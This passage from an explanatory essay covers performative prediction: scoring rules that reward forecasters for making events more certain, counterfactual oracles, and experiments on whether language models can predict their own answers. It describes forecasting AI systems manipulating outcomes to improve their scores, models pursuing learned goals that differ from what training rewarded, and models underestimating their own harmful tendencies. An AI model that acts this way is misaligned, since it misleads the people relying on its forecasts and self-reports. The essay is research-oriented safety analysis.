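| 0.25 | 65% | 61.25% | 3.75 points |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 4 points |

With weak influence, the forecaster exaggerates only a little. The error is largest when the influence is moderate. With a slope of 0.9, the announcement is nearly accurate again, but only because it has raised the risk of a shortage from 60% to 96%. Someone who checked the station's record would find a small error and might not notice the increased risk in the town.

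As the slope approaches 1, the forecaster can end up giving almost any forecast, however far from the accurate one. In an example that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proofs, the response function rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, then stays flat. The only accurate forecast is 80%, which has an expected squared error of 0.16. But announcing 0% lowers the true chance to 2.4%, so the expected squared error is only 0.024. If the event is a petrol shortage, announcing 0% leaves everyone better off, but the score would equally favour a forecast that made things worse by the same amount.

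For two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, in which the penalty for a small error grows in proportion to e^(Kp). If the response function is a straight line with slope L, the best-scoring forecast exceeds the true chance by at most L/K. With K = 50, the station scores best by announcing 62%, which makes the true chance 61%.

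The disadvantage is that the same small error matters about 4,000 times as much at a probability of two thirds as at one half. A human forecaster might stand to lose a few cents at one half and over a hundred dollars at two thirds, and a trained model might learn very little about events with probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary this extremely. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence.

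They also simulated 948 random linear response functions with five outcomes. Under the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to squared error, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. These toy cases assume a forecaster that knows exactly how people will respond. A real system would have to learn this, so the figures are better evidence about what the score rewards than about what a trained model would do.

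Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Chan adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but these rules need more information than the usual record of forecasts and outcomes.

### Forecasts for a world in which nobody listens

One remedy is to ask the forecaster about a world that its forecast can't influence. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed such "counterfactual oracles" in 2017. A random device occasionally hides the machine's answer from everyone, and the developers score only the hidden answers. The machine can't improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

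If the chance of a petrol shortage is 30% in a week without a broadcast, the machine does best by answering 30%. Broadcasting that answer would raise the chance above 30%, so listeners would have to understand that the forecast describes a week without a broadcast. The forecast could still help officials who want to know how serious a problem would be if nobody acted.

If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the developers need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and nobody can use the hidden ones. Hiding more answers gives more training data but makes the machine less useful.

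Other forecasters can also lead a forecaster to make self-fulfilling predictions. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell imagines a machine whose model of the world includes another predictor whose forecasts always seem to come true. The machine rules out any future in which that predictor is wrong, so it may settle on a fixed point even if its model doesn't include itself. Maxwell therefore suggests asking what would happen if people ignored every such predictor, existing or future. Anyone who wanted to respond to the answer could then ask what a particular action would lead to.

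Asking a model to suppose that nobody listens is riskier than hiding answers at random. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor given an unusual observation infers whatever would best explain it. For example, a well-informed model told that a researcher has left the San Francisco area might infer an earthquake. A model told that nobody heard the petrol forecast might infer a power cut, which would change its estimate of a shortage. Hiding answers with a random device avoids this, because the device's result gives no evidence about petrol.

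### Forecasts for each possible action

In the Covid example, Boeken and colleagues avoid the contradiction by asking what would happen with and without social distancing. That question has an accurate answer, but they show that ordinary scoring still may not reward the forecaster for giving it.

Suppose an official will choose whichever of two programmes has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% for the first and 25% for the second. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the official chooses the first, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports the second honestly but claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the official chooses the second, and the expected error falls to about 0.19 because the second programme's outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast is never tested, and the official has chosen a programme that is half as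 likely to succeed.

One solution is to reward the forecaster according to how well the chosen programme turns out. The forecaster then earns the most if the official chooses the better programme, but could still exaggerate its chances. Boeken and colleagues add a reward for accuracy that is smaller than the difference in value between the programmes, so it can't change which choice earns the forecaster the most. If the official chooses as expected and knows a minimum size for that difference, the forecast for the chosen programme will be accurate, but the forecast for the rejected one can still be wrong.

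Another solution, credited to Chen and colleagues, is for the official to choose at random and divide the score by the probability of the choice. If the official picks the second programme 5% of the time, the score for its forecast is multiplied by twenty when it is picked. The forecaster then has to be honest about both programmes, but people sometimes get the worse one so that the official can check a forecast.

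Accurate conditional forecasts also make retraining easier. If the result of each action doesn't depend on the forecast, a model trained on enough data about every action can learn the right answers in one round. Boeken and colleagues show that such a model can be both stable and optimal, unlike the petrol forecast. A model can't learn this way about an action that nobody takes. The method also requires that the forecast affect events only through actions the forecaster can list, but a bank run involves thousands of depositors acting separately. Even correct forecasts can lead to harmful decisions, as shown in 2025 work by van Amsterdam and colleagues that Boeken and colleagues cite.

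### Scoring that leaves out the influence

Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the forecast's inaccuracy and ignoring how uncertain the event is. On the petrol question, the penalty would be (p − f(p))², which is 0 if the forecaster announces 0.6 and 0.04 if it announces 1. This penalty is hard to apply because nobody observes f(p), only whether there was a shortage.

Several similar cases make it possible to estimate the penalty. Suppose the station makes the same announcement in n similar towns, and a fraction r of them have shortages. Boeken and colleagues estimate the penalty as (r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1), where the second term removes the part of the error that comes from chance. If the station announces 1 in twenty towns and sixteen have shortages, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.16/19, or about 0.032. The estimate varies between groups of towns, but its average is exactly 0.04.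 Even two towns are enough to give the forecaster the right incentive, though the estimate is then very noisy. The method can't be used for a single bank on a single day, because there is no second case.

The stop-gradient doesn't need repeated cases of this kind, because each update moves the forecast towards what happened. Some markets have a similar effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight in a prediction market, the price ends up close to a fixed point. A small trader can hardly move the price, so they gain little by trying to change the outcome. In work from 2025 that Boeken and colleagues mention, Rubi Hudson has several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss.

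All these methods reward accuracy without rewarding a forecaster for making events more certain, but they don't reliably lead to the best of several accurate forecasts. With gradient updates, the newspaper could still announce a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run, depending on where it started. Treutlein and Hudson consider such a forecaster safer than one that picks a fixed point for its score, especially if only one fixed point exists and it is harmless. They still think the safest option is to ask only about things the forecast can't affect. They also warn that a model may learn a different goal from the one its training rewards, and pursue it on new questions.

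A later stage of development can also undo the protection. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search over training settings that keeps the learning algorithm with the lowest total error. Suppose engineers train twenty versions of the petrol forecaster with stop-gradients, let each one broadcast in its own group of towns for several years, and keep the version with the smallest squared error. A version that happens to overstate the risk will tend to win, because its announcements make shortages more certain. By choosing that version, the engineers reward its influence on shortages, even though none of the individual training updates did.

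## What experiments show about language models predicting their own answers

Researchers can ask a language model how it would respond to a prompt, then give it that prompt in a separate session and compare its response with the prediction. In one test, the prompt is the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and the model has to name the next country. In the first session, the researchers ask what the second character of its answer would be. In the second, they give it only the list. If it answers "Togo", the correct prediction was "o".

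Researchers test whether a model can predict its own answer by asking about a property of that answer, such as one of its letters. If they asked which country the model would add to a list, it could ignore the word "would" and continue the list. They usually forbid written reasoning too, since a model that wrote down "Togo" first would only have to read off the letter. They also compare the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. If a model gives even numbers 80% of the time, anyone can be right 80% of the time by predicting "even".

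This task avoids the regress of self-simulation because the model predicts its answer to a separate, shorter prompt. It has to predict that answer, "Togo", in order to output "o". It can work out "Togo" internally without also working out what it will say about "Togo".

### Comparison with an outside predictor

A model could predict itself accurately without special access to itself, just as Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch order from his past orders. To test for such access, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's predictions of its own answers with a second model's predictions of those answers. This early controlled test, first released in October 2024, was run on Meta's Llama 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

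Without special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues then trained each model further on 30,000 questions about its own hypothetical answers. When they tested the models on six sets of prompts left out of this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4%.

Next, they trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of facts about Llama, and had both models predict Llama's answers. Llama was right 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, the more capable model, only 31.8%. When both models predicted GPT-4o's answers instead, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain both results. More data wouldn't have closed the gap in predicting Llama, because GPT-4o's accuracy stopped improving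 at 35.2%, after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

The trained models could also forecast how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should give a 70% chance that the second character is "a". On a task like this, training Llama to predict itself cut its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while another model trained to predict Llama had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's single most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about these percentages. The effect was weaker for other properties of Llama's answers.

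### When the behaviour changes

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself change when its answers change. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples included no questions about how GPT-4o would answer a prompt. The second round of training also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts it hadn't seen, and the researchers tested it on those prompts.

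The changed model's predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%. The difference was largest, at 76% versus 24%, for questions about whether its answer would reflect a particular ethical stance, such as favouring wealth.

GPT-4o's predictions shifted even though it had seen no examples of the correct new predictions. A self-model built from past answers would have kept predicting the old ones. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, first working out internally what it would answer and then working out the property it has to report. If so, the same machinery produces both the answer and the prediction, so a change in one immediately carries over to the other.

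Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found something similar in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its replies to 500 questions. When they then asked it to predict its first or second word, which it had not been trained to do, its predictions had moved towards the new words. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-4o result because the model had been trained on the same prompts, and it could have got the first word right by simply replying as usual.

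These results count against the idea that an output must change slowly for a forecaster to know it. A forecaster that recomputes its answer each time has no remembered answers to unlearn. But GPT-4o was wrong about its new answers nearly two thirds of the time, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker results. The behaviour also changed only once, and the change did not depend on the predictions. The test therefore covers the half of Demski's conjecture about fast change, but not the half about an output that anticipates its own shifts.

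### Long answers and unfamiliar tasks

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a full pass through its network for each. In one pass, it may be able to work out both its next word and that word's second letter. Writing a film review takes hundreds of passes, and each depends on the words already written.

The failures fit this explanation. In the 2024 version of their paper, Binder and colleagues report that trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer at predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. GPT-4o failed to predict even the third word of an answer.

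On another task, the models could predict their own behaviour, but no better than a different model trained on that behaviour. The researchers asked a model to predict whether it would switch its answer if a user replied, "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, scored 76.5%.

Training models to predict their own answers also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. On a set of tests called the Situational Awareness Dataset, the trained models improved consistently only at predicting tokens, a task that resembled their training.

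### Is the advantage about the self?

Critics have questioned what the comparison between models proves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that Binder's models needed fine-tuning to show the effect, and that two models with different training may differ in ways unrelated to introspection. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in tests without fine-tuning, models' stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

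Another explanation is that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic discusses work that found this effect of similarity and no further advantage when models predicted themselves. Belinda Li and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They fine-tuned various models to explain a fixed target model's internal workings. A copy of the target did better than other models, including more capable ones, but accuracy also rose with a model's similarity to the target.

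Lindsey still thinks that models predict themselves better than others predict them, because each has access to the concepts it has learned, but he doesn't think this shows any awareness of their own processing. That seems a fair reading. If a near-copy would predict a model equally well, the model's access isn't exclusive, but its self-predictions are just as accurate. Whether the access is exclusive matters for claims about introspection, and much less for how well a forecaster can know its own output.

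Other apparent successes turned out to need no access to the model's internals. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which other models judged the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that self-reflection gave no advantage, and that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally claimed a high temperature regardless of the actual setting. The test was hard to pass, though, because software normally applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network has little evidence of the temperature except the words that come out.

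Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models or better. When Singh and colleagues removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the input, the models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the most common label. They accept that Binder's result may show access that an outsider lacks, but add that a model can simulate its own answer without monitoring its internal states. That is correct, but an accurate self-forecast doesn't require such monitoring.

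### Newer tests on single answers

In 2026, Naphade and colleagues found that models without fine-tuning predicted themselves better, on average, than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The models had to predict any of the first ten words of their replies, say without reasoning which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it, and work out which of five similar questions had produced a given reply. However, the study compared self-prediction with the average of the other models, which is easier to beat than the best or the most similar of them.

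Naphade and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 predicted the choice it would make in a dilemma after reasoning at length, its prediction was closer to that choice than its immediate answer was. They conclude that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. But they also found, in another model, that asking for a prediction spread the network's attention more widely over the text, and they suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis. Asking for a prediction may therefore have made GPT-5.2 analyse the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its prediction closer to the reasoned answer without any self-knowledge.

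A model's explanations also seem to contain information about that model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its other answers, compared with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family tested, even when the outside model was stronger.

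*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reports less favourable results. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine trials out of ten and Gemini in all ten. Asked separately whether the addition would change their answer, both answered no. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a small task would use at least one function from a list of standard functions, but only one of its five attempts did. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate errors. Across the whole benchmark, models predicted their own behaviour better than a rule that always predicts their typical behaviour, but far from perfectly.

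Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve three open models' predictions, rewarding accuracy. When they trained models to estimate how often altering the prompt would change an answer, Qwen could predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself. But in the pairing of Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B, models had an advantage in predicting their own answers. On this task, a model's general ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

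### Predicting tendencies

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against self-knowledge in current models. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way, instead of predicting a single answer. One of their nine evaluations measures how often a model gives up a correct exam answer when a user objects, separately for each exam subject. The model's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual rates across subjects, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

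The experiment included nine models, three of them tested with reasoning both on and off. The key comparison is between questions about the model itself and the same questions about AI systems in general.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
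| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI in general. Their correlation with its own behaviour was only 0.02 higher than their correlation with other models' behaviour. Predicting a model's behaviour from the average behaviour of other models, without using any model's answers, gave a correlation of 0.53.

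The models differed in ways they could have predicted. On some evaluations, such as whether a model breaks a company's rules while serving customers, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model. Access to records didn't help much. When a model was given its own measured behaviour on related cases, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a separate model given the same records.

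The one clear effect of asking about the model itself was a lower estimate on six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Models given only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably better. Self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.02 higher than those from smaller models, though the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

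Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training on four newer models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. The other two improved by about 10 points. So the training effect is real, although Blandfort and Pawar didn't repeat the comparison with an outside predictor. The same training hardly changed how well the models predicted their rates. Llama's correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19.

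The positive and negative results seem to be mostly about different abilities. Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain the difference. A model's answer to one prompt exists somewhere in the pass that produces it, so training only has to connect that information to the prediction. The rate at which the model gives up correct answers is spread over thousands of possible conversations and isn't present in any single pass, so the model could learn it only as a fact about itself, as an outsider would.

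The explanation fits the earlier evidence. Binder's models succeeded on single words but failed on stories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that programs for explaining a model's internal activity usually work better when researchers build them from that same model. This finding also concerns information present while the model runs. But nobody has yet looked inside a model to check whether its rates are absent. Llama also had no advantage in predicting its own wavering, so even short answers don't guarantee an advantage.

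### Predictions that affect the answer

In all these self-prediction tests, the model predicts in one session and answers in another, so the prediction can't influence the answer. Blandfort and Pawar list this as an assumption of their method and mention that it sometimes fails in surveys of people, where asking about a behaviour can change it.

The only clear feedback loop in their results came from training, because training a model to describe its tendency to say yes also changed that tendency. They fine-tuned four models on records of each model's tendency, measured by how much more often it endorses a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. In Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the tendency moved by about 5 percentage points or less, and the predictions scored almost the same against the old behaviour as against the new. In Llama, it moved by 27 points, and the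 two scores differed by 0.20.

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem and say that the trained Llama partly describes the model as it was before training. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen2.5-72B the difference between the two scores was in the opposite direction. Blandfort and Pawar trained each model for only one round. Further rounds on the new behaviour might make the model's descriptions match its behaviour, as the radio station's corrections did for its forecasts, if each round changed the behaviour less than the one before. Zeng and colleagues tried something similar, repeatedly remeasuring a model's behaviour during training. This made no significant difference to the results, presumably because their training changed the behaviour so little.

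Tasks that involve copies of a model come closer to a loop within a single exchange. In Naphade and colleagues' game, a model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses it. The first copy does best if it anticipates how the second will respond, and its clues then shape that response. Nearly every model scored above 90%, so the scores are little help in judging how well models anticipate. Binder and colleagues tested whether copies of a model could coordinate when the right output for each depended on what the other would do. Training models to predict their own behavior did not clearly improve their coordination.

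The models in these experiments never see their own predictions before answering, so the results provide no evidence on whether a language model's predictions about itself would settle or swing back and forth if its answers depended on them.

Some people argue that language models already face this situation whenever they act. On this view, a model that controls software predicts what it will do, and the prediction comes true because the software carries it out. An action is then a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it, like the robot's belief that its arm will go up. This may be a useful way to describe such systems, but the argument rests on how models are built and trained, and the self-prediction experiments don't test it.

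A direct test could use a task like the tourist office's, in which the model forecasts a number, sees that forecast, and has to revise it under a known response function. Researchers could vary the function's slope to check whether the model's revisions converge where simple repeated correction would fail, and whether it can predict its final number. They would learn less by telling the model to do the opposite of its prediction, which would only recreate Ismael's box, or by leaving it free to answer, because it could then simply do what it had predicted, as the diner could.
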